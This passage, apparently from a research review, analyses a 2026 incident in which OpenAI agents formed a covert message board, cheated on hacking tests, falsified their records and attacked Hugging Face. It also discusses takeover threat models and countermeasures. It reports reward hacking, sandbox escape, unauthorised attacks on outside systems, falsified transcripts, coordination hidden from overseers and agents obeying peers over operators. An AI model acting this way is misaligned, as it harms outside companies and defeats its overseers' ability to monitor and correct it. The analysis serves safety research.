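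The store also contained plenty of cheating outside the conversation. The part that held the messages also held about 18.8 million other entries. Based on a sample, METR believes that more than 90% of these came from agents cheating on hacking tasks, and fewer than 5% from ordinary use. We can't tell from this how many agents would have cheated without the board, because one agent can create thousands of entries and some of these agents had read the board.

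Selection explains the attack on Hugging Face less well. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to get private data out of the company's servers. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90%. Many of these agents had been on the board for hours, with the same tasks and the same interest in cheating, so something other than their initial inclinations must explain the rise.

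### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks, or roughly 270 to 360 of the 898, are impossible to solve through the specified flaw. This was unintentional, as it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. The earlier board may have had a similar origin. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI executives said that the agents that began leaving notes in May had training tasks that should have been impossible within the limits of their environment.

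An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, but most agents with impossible tasks never joined the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. Even if it had launched only 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, 6,000 to 8,000 would have had an impossible one. An agent can also look for help when its task is possible. The agents on the German wiki had answerable questions but very little time.

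An agent given an impossible task can also report it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. So bad tasks alone don't explain why these agents cheated.

### What training may have taught them

OpenAI found evidence that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task. OpenAI also called its research model "highly persistent". Persistence gives an agent more time to find a board, and OpenAI's technical report warns that it "can amplify misalignment".

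Unlike those habits, deference to other agents would not show up in an isolated agent. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. METR had no mandate to investigate this. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part.

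If that is right, the training and the board caused the behaviour together, because a readiness to follow other agents has no effect until another agent writes. Removing either the training or the board might have prevented it. Anderson would find this explanation less worrying than the alternative, that agents learned to band together because it helps them get high scores on all kinds of tasks. Knowing whether Anthropic trains its agents in a similar way would help to decide between the two explanations, since agents running on its Mythos 5 also contacted one another without permission.

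### The reasons agents gave

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack from around 8:00 to 9:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. The reading agents tagged every motive they detected, so one transcript could have several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
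| A solution to the task, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, empowering the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The tagging agents also judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or earlier records. METR considers these motives hard to separate, because an agent might want the records in order to learn about the scorer. It did not have time to inspect the tags in detail and warns that they may contain errors.

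At least 54 of the 100 agents had neither an assignment nor a wish to help others among their tagged motives. This fits poorly with METR's own summary, which gives "a general inclination to help their 'peers'" as one of the main reasons for joining.

But the table probably understates the board's influence. Wanting to know how the scorer worked does not by itself lead an agent to Hugging Face, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. 100 agents probably wouldn't have settled on the same long shot within an hour if they hadn't been reading the same messages.

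In one widely quoted piece of reasoning, an agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This supports two of the explanations, the impossible task and peer influence, and we can't tell whether the agent would have stopped if either had been missing. Vaid's randomised experiments make peer influence plausible, though they involved copying a teammate's code, which is much less serious than attacking a company.

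### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model can behave alike without influencing one another, as when agents independently gave their stories the same title. Anderson distinguishes behaviour that spreads between agents from behaviour triggered by something in their shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website. The paper on ExploitGym was a shared trigger of this kind, because it led many agents to expect a check that did not exist. Anthropic also warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes for everyone.

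The falsified transcripts give a rough idea of how much the agents' similarity can explain. At least three agents seem to have falsified parts of their own records before anyone posted a widely noticed method for doing so. One agent then posted a version that others could easily reuse, and by the end of that day, 9 July, at least 30 agents had falsified records. Similarity can account for the first few, but sharing better explains most of the rest. METR had to reconstruct the times, so the order of events could be wrong.

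The agents' similarity also made the board easier to use. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the reader was a copy of the writer and had a similar task.

### Ability without a change of heart

The group could also learn things a lone agent could not, because some experiments gave results only after the agent that ran them had shut down. About half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare such an experiment, which revealed a detail of how the scorer ran.

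Anderson argues that sharing methods lets agents carry out an attack that they might otherwise have failed at. Working in parallel also lets attackers do more before defenders respond. Neither effect requires any agent to become less aligned. An agent that would have attacked Hugging Face on its first day, had it known how, looks the same in the participation figures as one that joined because others had. Participation jumped from 20% to over 90% when an agent posted a working method and others visibly began using it, so we can't tell from the jump whether added capability or peer influence caused it.

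### Loyalty or exchange

There are two main explanations for why the agents helped each other. *When models identify as a swarm* proposes that agents came to see themselves as members of a collective, and that this identity may have spread through the board. It argues that a model's sense of what it is depends partly on how others treat it, and that this effect should be stronger between copies of a model because they can also imitate each other. Agents with a strong group identity would write more messages that encourage it, which would draw in more agents.

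The agents may instead have helped because they expected to benefit in return. One agent reasoned that helping another would not directly advance its own task but might free someone to find an approach that worked for everybody. METR also found two agents that agreed to run the same check for each other, so that it would continue if one crashed.

Reciprocity can't explain help from agents that were about to shut down. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes near the end of its run, and another agent prepared an experiment knowing it would never see the evidence. Loyalty could explain such help, but so could other motives. Some volunteers thought they had little to lose, and another wrote, "We should obey collective", which sounds more like deference than loyalty.

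METR's table can't show which reading is right because it puts helping peers, empowering the collective and reciprocity under one tag. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that their run will end before anyone can repay them, and telling others that their partners run on a different model. If the first group still helped, reciprocity would be an incomplete explanation. If the second group helped less, that would support shared identity.

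### When safe members form an unsafe group

A group can also behave worse than its members would alone, even if none of them change. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans oversee it and switch it off.

They start with one agent and one action, whose value u the agent does not know. The agent can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait for a human who knows u to decide. Waiting is useful because the human can block a harmful action. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

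e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent that waits for the human corrigible. An agent will not wait if it is very sure of the answer or has little faith in the human's judgement.

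In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each believes that, run alone, its own campaign would be worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other had switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The table shows what each agent expects.

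| Choice | Either agent, if the other scraps its campaign | Agent 1, if agent 2 launches | Agent 2, if agent 1 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ask the human | 0.49 | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Scrap | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Once agent 2 launches its campaign, agent 1 expects that campaign to lose money. If agent 1 asks the human, the human might let agent 2's campaign run alone, so agent 1 does better by launching its own and taking part of the budget. Agent 2 reasons the same way. Both launching without approval is the only pair of non-random choices that neither agent would abandon on its own.

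If the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, whatever its size. Even a small bonus for acting together can break this guarantee. If the bonus is 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own action will value it at 0.55 when the other agent acts. That is above the limit, so the agent will stop waiting.

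The main proof of failure concerns two agents that answer to the same human. They choose at the same time, cannot communicate, have fixed beliefs and know each other's beliefs. The proof shows that individual corrigibility is not enough, but it does not model a message board. The July agents also almost never considered consulting a human.

Communication might even help agents avoid a bad outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' AI systems responding to a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. A system that expects the other to wait does better by waiting (6 against 4), but one that expects the other to act does better by acting (3 against 2). A believable message that one system will wait could therefore keep both from acting.

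### Teams compared with single agents

The agents in Shen and colleagues' teams did communicate, and their transcripts show how a team can end up ignoring objections. In the consultancy tasks, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not. The specialists ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. The final proposal therefore drew mostly on agents that had not objected, even though nobody had changed the objectors' minds.

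Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the team's structure, which had little effect across 90 sampled organisations. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 with Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.05 with Opus 4.5. For a news recommendation system it stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone. Agents that are safe alone can therefore be unsafe in a team with some models and tasks, but not with all of them.

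*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar comparison in a simulated service company. Five agents with different jobs handled a customer's outage. Each shortened the explanation to suit its own role, until the company's records no longer included the cause. All five received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they did not correct the records, and the billing system did not show that the customer's case was due for credit and review. A single agent in the same scenario did not make this mistake.

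The author had tried several other scenarios in which teams behaved properly, so the result shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. In some of those scenarios, the problem didn't appear because every agent could read the same lasting memo, so a shared board could prevent this kind of failure. As in Shen and colleagues' study, the damage came at least partly from dividing up the work.

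### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Comparing agents with and without a board would measure its total effect, but would not explain it. Each explanation needs its own comparison.

| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Agents that find a board and agents given one at random | Those that find it misbehave more |
| Task design | Solvable and impossible tasks, with no board | Agents misbehave mainly on impossible tasks |
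| Training | The same model with and without training to work under other agents | The trained version follows more assignments |
| Similarity | Isolated copies and isolated agents on different models | The copies choose the same forbidden act more often |
| Peer influence | A board showing that others are attacking but not how, and an empty board | More agents attack after seeing the posts |
| Added capability | A board with a working method but no sign that others used it, and an empty board | More agents attack after seeing the method |

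The last two comparisons matter most for the July attack. Researchers could combine them by randomly assigning agents a board that is empty or that contains only the method, only the news that others are attacking, or both. Vaid came closest to this design by changing the label on a cheat but not its code.

OpenAI could run such an experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with no route to real systems, but most of the attackers ran on the research model, and the results might not apply to it. OpenAI's existing records could also help. Agents ran for about 20 hours before the first board that METR knows of, and many later agents never used one. If few of those agents tried to attack outside companies, that would be evidence the board mattered, though agents that never found it may also have been less inclined to cheat.

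## Would such a group take up more dangerous goals than its members had?

The July agents were trying to pass their tests, and as far as METR could tell, that was still their only goal when they broke into Hugging Face. Anderson argues that later groups may differ, because a group of misaligned agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents it formed from, which makes it more dangerous. An ambitious goal here is one that takes a lot of resources, such as computing power or access to systems. Anderson calls the July evidence mixed but expects the tendency to strengthen as models improve.

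The argument depends on claims about how groups form, how their goals change and which groups survive. Anderson says the core of the argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on "indirect takeover risk from agent swarms". Takeover here means AI systems seizing control from people.

### Who asks for help

An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to persuade or coerce others into helping. If so, the agents that start and enlarge groups will be more ambitious than average.

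The events of July support only part of this argument. Agents mostly looked for one another after getting stuck, which is consistent with Anderson's argument. But they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and retrieving one flag is about as modest a goal as an agent can have. Anderson answers that more capable agents will complete ordinary tasks alone, so those that still get stuck will be the ones with the most ambitious goals.

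That may not hold in testing. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that models quickly solve the possible tasks in a test, which leaves the impossible ones. Developers could therefore keep producing many stuck agents with modest goals, however good the models get.

An agent with a more ambitious goal may also find fewer helpers. The July agents could all gain from a trick that fooled the scorer, but an agent that wanted control of a company's computers would have to recruit agents that gained nothing from it. Any of them could object publicly, as some of DeepMind's mathematics agents did when others cheated.

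### Which goals spread

If agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, goals that require influence should become more common, because agents that hold them will try harder to pass them on. Anderson considers this step more speculative than the one about how such a group forms.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes the same argument about AI systems with long-term memory, meaning notes that last across many tasks. In its example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally leaves a note to make later copies care more. Over time the concern could grow strong enough to motivate copies to take power over the developer. Copies without the concern have no reason to leave such notes, so the memory gives a biased picture of what the copies want.

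Redwood Research called this risk speculative when it published the idea, because nobody had seen a clear example or knew what medium the values would spread through. The July board was such a medium, but the agents used it mainly to share methods for passing tests.

How far a goal spreads depends on both how hard agents promote it and how readily others adopt it. An agent that urges an ambitious goal on 20 others gains one convert if 5% adopt it, while an agent that mentions a handy trick to four others gains two if half of them use it. Anderson concedes that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread better after correcting for how often agents try to spread them. The experiments so far suggest that they don't. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, even when agents were told to promote them, whereas Vaid's agents copied cheats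 that no teammate had recommended.

Each of the July agents started with its own task, but the largest projects aimed to get hundreds of agents past the scorer, and some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help. *When models identify as a swarm* suggests that agents that see themselves as part of a collective will put its interests first and accept tasks that do nothing for their own goals. This is a kind of drift towards a larger goal, but it was the same goal extended to more agents. Nothing METR reported suggests that the group took up any goal other than passing.

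### What survives a shutdown

Monitoring and accidents both remove some groups, and Anderson expects the survivors to be more covert and persistent, "and thus more ambitious". The inference about ambition is the weakest, because a group can survive simply because staff overlooked it, whatever its goals are.

Anderson's evidence is that OpenAI erased the first board without recognising what it was, and agents then set up another. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, tells the story more dramatically in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, describing three AI "civilizations" that each arose after the last was destroyed.

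The second group was not a continuation of the first in any ordinary sense. OpenAI had newly launched the second group's agents, and they had no old messages to read. They started two boards independently of each other, so agents seem to have discovered the idea of a board repeatedly.

But the research model had been in training while the first board was up, so it could have kept a habit after the text was gone. Cotra understands OpenAI's report to mean that training may have directly rewarded using the software store as a message board, or at least that the behaviour occurred during training. The July agents' eagerness to join is consistent with such a habit. Researchers could test whether the agents were repeating a habit or discovering the idea anew by putting models with no such training in the same situation and seeing how often they start a board.

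The link between the second and third groups is clearer. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that on 19 July, agents that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack regained administrator control with keys the earlier group had left behind. Patel and Cotra both conclude from OpenAI's report that these agents also finished replacing impossible test programs with easier ones, which the earlier group had tried and failed to do.

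The survivors were not necessarily more covert or more ambitious. The first board lasted more than seven weeks, until its own traffic crashed the store. According to Cotra, the agents of 19 July were so conspicuous after gaining control that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut them down. They got further than their predecessors, but they ran on a more capable model and had inherited the others' tools, either of which could explain it. In any case, three groups at one company would be too few to show selection.

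Anderson also describes a slower form of selection, through training. Accounts of the incident will end up in the text that future models learn from, and filtering may not remove every trace. Anderson expects little effect from one incident, but thinks repeated incidents could make each generation of models more inclined to form groups. No measurements support this forecast yet.

### Modest goals and ambitious methods

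Cotra's concern does not depend on agents acquiring more ambitious goals. In a blog post that Patel quotes, Cotra wrote that the events of July seemed "more than 50% of the way" from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI. Cotra was comparing the severity of incidents, not estimating a 50% probability of takeover.

Part of the reason is how long the agents persisted. A year earlier, an agent's cheating was typically opportunistic and took minutes, such as editing the tests its program had to pass. The most ambitious cases in an earlier METR report lasted hours. In one, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks and tried to hack into METR to restore it. The July projects ran for days, and Cotra thinks the agents would have kept going for weeks. Cotra is also troubled that the volunteers were willing to risk their own tasks for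 others.

The agents also collected resources without knowing exactly how they would use them. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the collective. Cotra sees this as a sign of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and freedom of action. If this is right, a group could become dangerous even if its only goal were still to pass a test. What happened in July supports this idea better than it supports Anderson's claim about goals, because the group's methods escalated a great deal while its goal hardly changed.

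Cotra's main forecast is that within six months, by early 2027, agents will be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on a company's computers that no human launched or monitors, unless companies' security improves dramatically. The July agents had fixed budgets, and METR believes they lacked the permissions to start more agents. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to do it, the method would have reached the board and the others would have used it. A rogue deployment could recruit each new model and tamper with its training. It might begin by helping other agents cheat and end up working mainly to perpetuate itself. This shift in goals is the drift argument again, with no additional evidence.

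The July agents made little effort to hide from people. Cotra suspects this depended on what they happened to read. If the ExploitGym paper had described human reviewers instead of an automatic check, the agents might have put the same effort into deceiving humans. This is plausible, since they took their research ideas from the paper, but nobody has tested it.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI systems have broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems. Full escape, and infiltration of an organisation from the inside, are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be close. Patel doubts that the last group of agents copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to outside machines, but notes that public evidence does not rule this out. An OpenAI researcher replied to Patel that the machines the agents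 took over were separate from those with access to the weights.

### An ordinary security failure?

The newsletter *Contraptions* describes two extreme views of the incident, one that it is the beginning of a machine civilisation and the other that it is an ordinary security failure involving weak sandboxes, exposed credentials and an irresponsible test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating factors, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

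The bluntest sceptic is Stewartson (2026), who argues in *“Swarms of Rogue Agents” Means MALWARE* that thousands of copies of one program used brute force on a problem they had been told to solve, and that the real scandal is OpenAI's management. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues.

Better containment would probably have prevented the attack, so the sceptics are right to emphasise it. But weak containment does more to explain how the agents got out than why hundreds of them attacked a company. "Brute force" is also a poor description of agents that divided up work and waited for one another's vetoes. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw.

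The hacking test may matter less than it seems. Cotra cites another case from OpenAI's account, in which an agent also broke out of its sandbox and cheated, this time on a biology task for which the tool it needed was missing or broken. Cotra concludes that impossible tasks matter more than hacking tasks, though one biology case is not enough to settle this. Cotra also accepts that a hacking task may have steered the July agents to the software store, and so to the board.

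Patel replies to the complaint about language that what matters is whether smarter models with similar incentives could manipulate the training of their successors, not whether we call the agents programs. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' better point, which is that agents seeking a score have not shown any wish for power. Cotra would largely agree with the sceptics about the agents' motives. The two sides disagree more about what score-seeking will lead to in more capable models, and Cotra's forecast already allows that better security could change the outcome.

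### Goals that depend on the situation

Many older arguments about AI takeover concern an agent that has the same goal in every context, whether it is writing poetry, fixing code or taking a test, and hides that goal until it sees a good opportunity. This is usually called scheming. A context-dependent goal arises only in some situations. The models on the July board were of the same kind that people use for relationship advice, and there is no sign that they were waiting for a chance to attack Hugging Face.

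A goal of this kind can still appear in many settings. Patel asked why agents whose training was over would care so much about a test that could no longer change them. Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless, so its developer would retrain it until it also tried hard outside training. The same retraining could make score-seeking carry over too.

Anderson worries that many copies may turn against their company at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of turning (an invented figure). If the agents are independent, about 10 will turn, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in a million. If they all react the same way to the same trigger, there is a 99% chance that none turn and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number that turn is 10 in both cases, but a company that can deal with 10 misbehaving agents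 may be unable to deal with 1,000.

Testing could easily miss such a trigger. If it appears in one situation in 1,000, a developer that tests 300 random situations has about a 74% chance of missing it. But if it is in a code repository that all the agents use, they could all encounter it on the same day. Anderson gives the example of every agent in a company's main repository suddenly attempting a takeover. The agents could do this without having a lasting goal, so evidence that current models lack one would not show that the company was safe. However, Anderson thinks such correlated failures are less risky than coordinated scheming.

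Redwood Research argues that models are unlikely to scheme consistently right after training, but that notes in a shared memory could turn an occasional schemer into a consistent one. A lasting goal would then come from the group's history, so a test before release would not find it.

How closely copies of a model act alike varies across the observed cases. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the July board when the attack began joined in, although only about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that ever used the board did. Patel says of agents with the same model and similar prompts that "it's like one guy, really", which fits the 533 fairly well. It does not fit DeepMind's mathematics agents, which also shared a model and a board, because more of them objected to the cheating than joined it.

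## Which monitoring and design choices have been proposed, and what supports them?

Better security can keep agents apart, but it doesn't remove their reasons for seeking each other out or change how they respond once they make contact. Other measures address these problems. Researchers have tested a few in controlled experiments, OpenAI has adopted several without showing how they affect a group of agents, and some are still only ideas.

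| Measure | Problem it addresses | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents | Contact between agents | In use at OpenAI, whose own tests found gaps |
| A central halt | Harm that continues after staff notice it | In use at OpenAI |
| A sanctioned, readable board | Communication that overseers can't see | Proposal |
| Removing impossible tasks | A shared motive to cheat | A strong association in the July records |
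| A way to report a broken task or alert a person | Agents that see no honest way out | Mixed results where agents had one |
| Leaders, stated priorities and reading messages first | Miscoordination | Controlled experiments |
| Stricter standing instructions | Attacks on outside systems | Preliminary tests at OpenAI |
| Training agents to decline requests | Deference to other agents | In development at OpenAI |
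| Monitoring each agent's reasoning and actions | Misbehaviour by individual agents | Tests on past cases |
| Reading the group's messages together | Harmless messages that add up | Experiments on short conversations |
| Monitors from another model family | Monitors that fail in the same way as the agents | Argument |
| Reputation, peer review and dissent | Misplaced trust | Argument |

### Isolation

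The July sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach the same software store, which could reach the internet. This shared service gave the agents both a message board and a way to reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing permissions, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's technical report adds that high-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, behind two independent layers of network controls. By November, frontier training had no live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

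Isolation works whatever the agents want, because an agent can't copy or obey another whose messages never reach it. But it is hard to make complete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These tests are meant to find such gaps, but OpenAI did not find an earlier one before a research model gained limited internet access in September. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

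The work also involves "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI. In August the company had already paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

Isolating agents can also make their tasks impossible. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left the first note in the software store. A developer that cuts agents off without checking what their tasks require may give them a reason to look for a way around the restriction.

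Isolation is unsuitable for agents that are supposed to work as a team. It also can't stop copies of a model from independently making the same bad choice.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, model output stops too, so a fault can't leave agents running with no way to stop them. Such a fault can presumably also interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

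Deciding to intervene takes much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Over the days METR studied, the July agents posted more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so a similar group could make considerable progress before anyone stopped it. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one case, with training work stopping automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

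On 27 June, staff found agents using the store as a message board and let the run continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. OpenAI's new response plan is better suited to that failure. According to the technical report, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs will be a reason to escalate, and the plan will specify who can pause work and who must approve a restart. The plan was still in development in August, and its effectiveness will depend on whether staff are willing to stop expensive work over signs such as odd folder names.

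OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration. It would be an evidence-based argument that the run's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. If Anderson is right about sudden, correlated failures, such an argument can't rest on evidence that models lack a lasting hidden goal.

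### A board that people can read

If agents are going to communicate, developers could give them an official board. Overseers would then know where to look and could keep a complete record. The software could also label each post with the agent that wrote it, which the July agents tried to do themselves with cryptographic signatures. Anthropic suggests a central forum so that agents can agree on rules for resources they would otherwise exhaust.

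A readable message board helps only if someone reads it. The May and June messages were on OpenAI's own server, and responders found them but didn't recognise how much they mattered. DeepMind's mathematics agents had an approved board, and cheating still spread among them in under half an hour.

An official board may also fail to stop agents from improvising others. OpenAI trains some models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had learned to use improvised channels, often after finding a note that another agent had left for itself. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents began using improvised channels because they generalised from training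 with the tool. If so, providing an official channel in some training tasks may encourage agents to use unofficial ones in others.

Some of the contagion risk depends on how many agents see each post. Wu and colleagues' epidemic model implies that cutting a post's readership from ten agents to four can be enough to make a cheat die out. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, few agents took up an idea that had to pass through a single intermediary. A developer could therefore use several small boards instead of one large one, or delete posts after a while. But this would also slow the spread of warnings and useful facts, and groups of agents already make poor decisions because decisive facts don't reach everyone.

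### Impossible tasks and honest exits

The July records closely link bad tasks to the board. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). According to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

This doesn't prove that removing those tasks would have prevented the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the more reasoning they did, and an agent that can't solve its task tends to keep reasoning, so smaller reasoning budgets might have helped too. Either change would make the test less informative, since OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do. A task that no model has solved may be impossible or just hard, and the hard but solvable ones are the most useful for measuring a stronger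 model. A compromise would be to keep the unsolved tasks but run them under tighter isolation.

A developer that can't identify which tasks are impossible can still reward agents for reporting them. OpenAI is extending the use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Permission to stop is not enough on its own for most models. Vaid's agents could abort and explain why, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so every time it saw an accepted cheat, but the OpenAI models in the same position mostly cheated.

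The reward for reporting a broken task is hard to set because the scorer may not know which tasks are broken either. Suppose that a pass earns 1 point, a report that the task is broken earns 0.3, and anything else earns nothing. An agent that gives its cheat a 10% chance of working scores higher on average by reporting. But if the scorer can't tell hard tasks from broken ones, an agent with a 20% chance of honestly solving a hard task also scores higher on average by reporting it as broken. Lowering the reward to 0.15 would keep the second agent working, but it would also tempt any agent whose cheat had a better than 15% chance of working.

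An agent may also need to report something outside its own task. DeepMind's agents had a channel for complaints and used it, while some of the July agents saw no way to alert anyone. These cases are not similar enough to show that a reporting route makes agents speak up. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving half the groups in an experiment like Vaid's a visible reporting route. In practice, the main cost of such a route would be staff to answer the reports, including mistaken ones.

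### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

The best-tested changes to group structure address miscoordination. Paliskara and colleagues found that teams with one agent per user did worse than a single agent serving everyone, and then tried several fixes.

Naming a leader and stating whose jobs had priority helped teams in the shared computing budget task. Opus 5 teams had achieved less than half the value that a single agent did, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The fix suits the problem because nobody in those teams had been setting priorities.

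In the group orders, the agent often placed the order without the special request in its context. Making agents read their messages before ordering fixed some of the failed orders, and this check has few drawbacks beyond a short delay. But even when the request had reached the agent, roughly a third or more of the final orders left it out, so reading messages is only part of the solution.

A leader doesn't help with every kind of work. Appointing a chief executive made little difference to the agents that built fantasy games for Anthropic, probably because a leader can rank computing jobs by their value, whereas none of the agents had a good idea of what would make a game fun. Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in this area and need a lot of human direction.

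Leadership also depends on agents following another agent's instructions, which is what went wrong in July. The manager on that board reduced duplicated effort too, but in support of cheating. A team with an appointed leader therefore needs a way for agents to verify who the leader is and what it may ask for.

### Instructions and training

The largest effect that OpenAI reports came from a simple change, which was to use the system prompt and scaffolding from Codex, its coding product. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. The July agents had a brief, generic one, while the Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds and avoid harm. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task, and it reports that the Codex prompt and scaffolding could reduce that rate to less than 1% of what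 it had been.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they changed the prompt and the scaffolding together. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some attackers in a very large group. If it had cut July's 700 to seven, those seven could still have posted a working method for others to find. An agent that follows instructions when working alone may also not follow them among peers. Vaid's agents had explicit rules against cheating, but 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat broke them. Still, telling agents to stay within their assigned target takes almost no effort, and it interferes less with a hacking test than a filter that blocks all hacking.

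Training would have to change how agents respond to one another. OpenAI is building exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even when they meet "persuasive peers". It has not yet shown that these exercises work for agents that share a message board.

The lesson is hard to specify because agents should listen to some of their peers. In July, one agent was clearly wrong to drop its scruples when another posted "GO". But another agent gave up a plan to deceive a dataset's owner because a peer vetoed it, and early warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. An agent trained to ignore everything on the board would have resisted the "GO" message but also missed the veto and the warnings.

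Agents could accept a request to stop from anyone but require proof of authority for a request to do more. This rule would separate many of these cases, with exceptions. Before copying private data from Hugging Face, an agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared, and they complied. One of them reasoned, "Need respect JAN hold", referring to the agent by its handle. The rule would have helped that theft, and it would let any agent stop all the others from working.

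Training agents to resist each other can also go wrong. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Anderson also worries that agents trained to hold on to their goals against other agents will resist correction by humans.

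Few standard tests would reveal such side effects. Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in companies' reports on new models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capabilities in Anthropic's report on Opus 5. Testing groups as well as individual agents before release is an obvious next step, though a small test group may behave differently from a large one in use.

### Watching each agent

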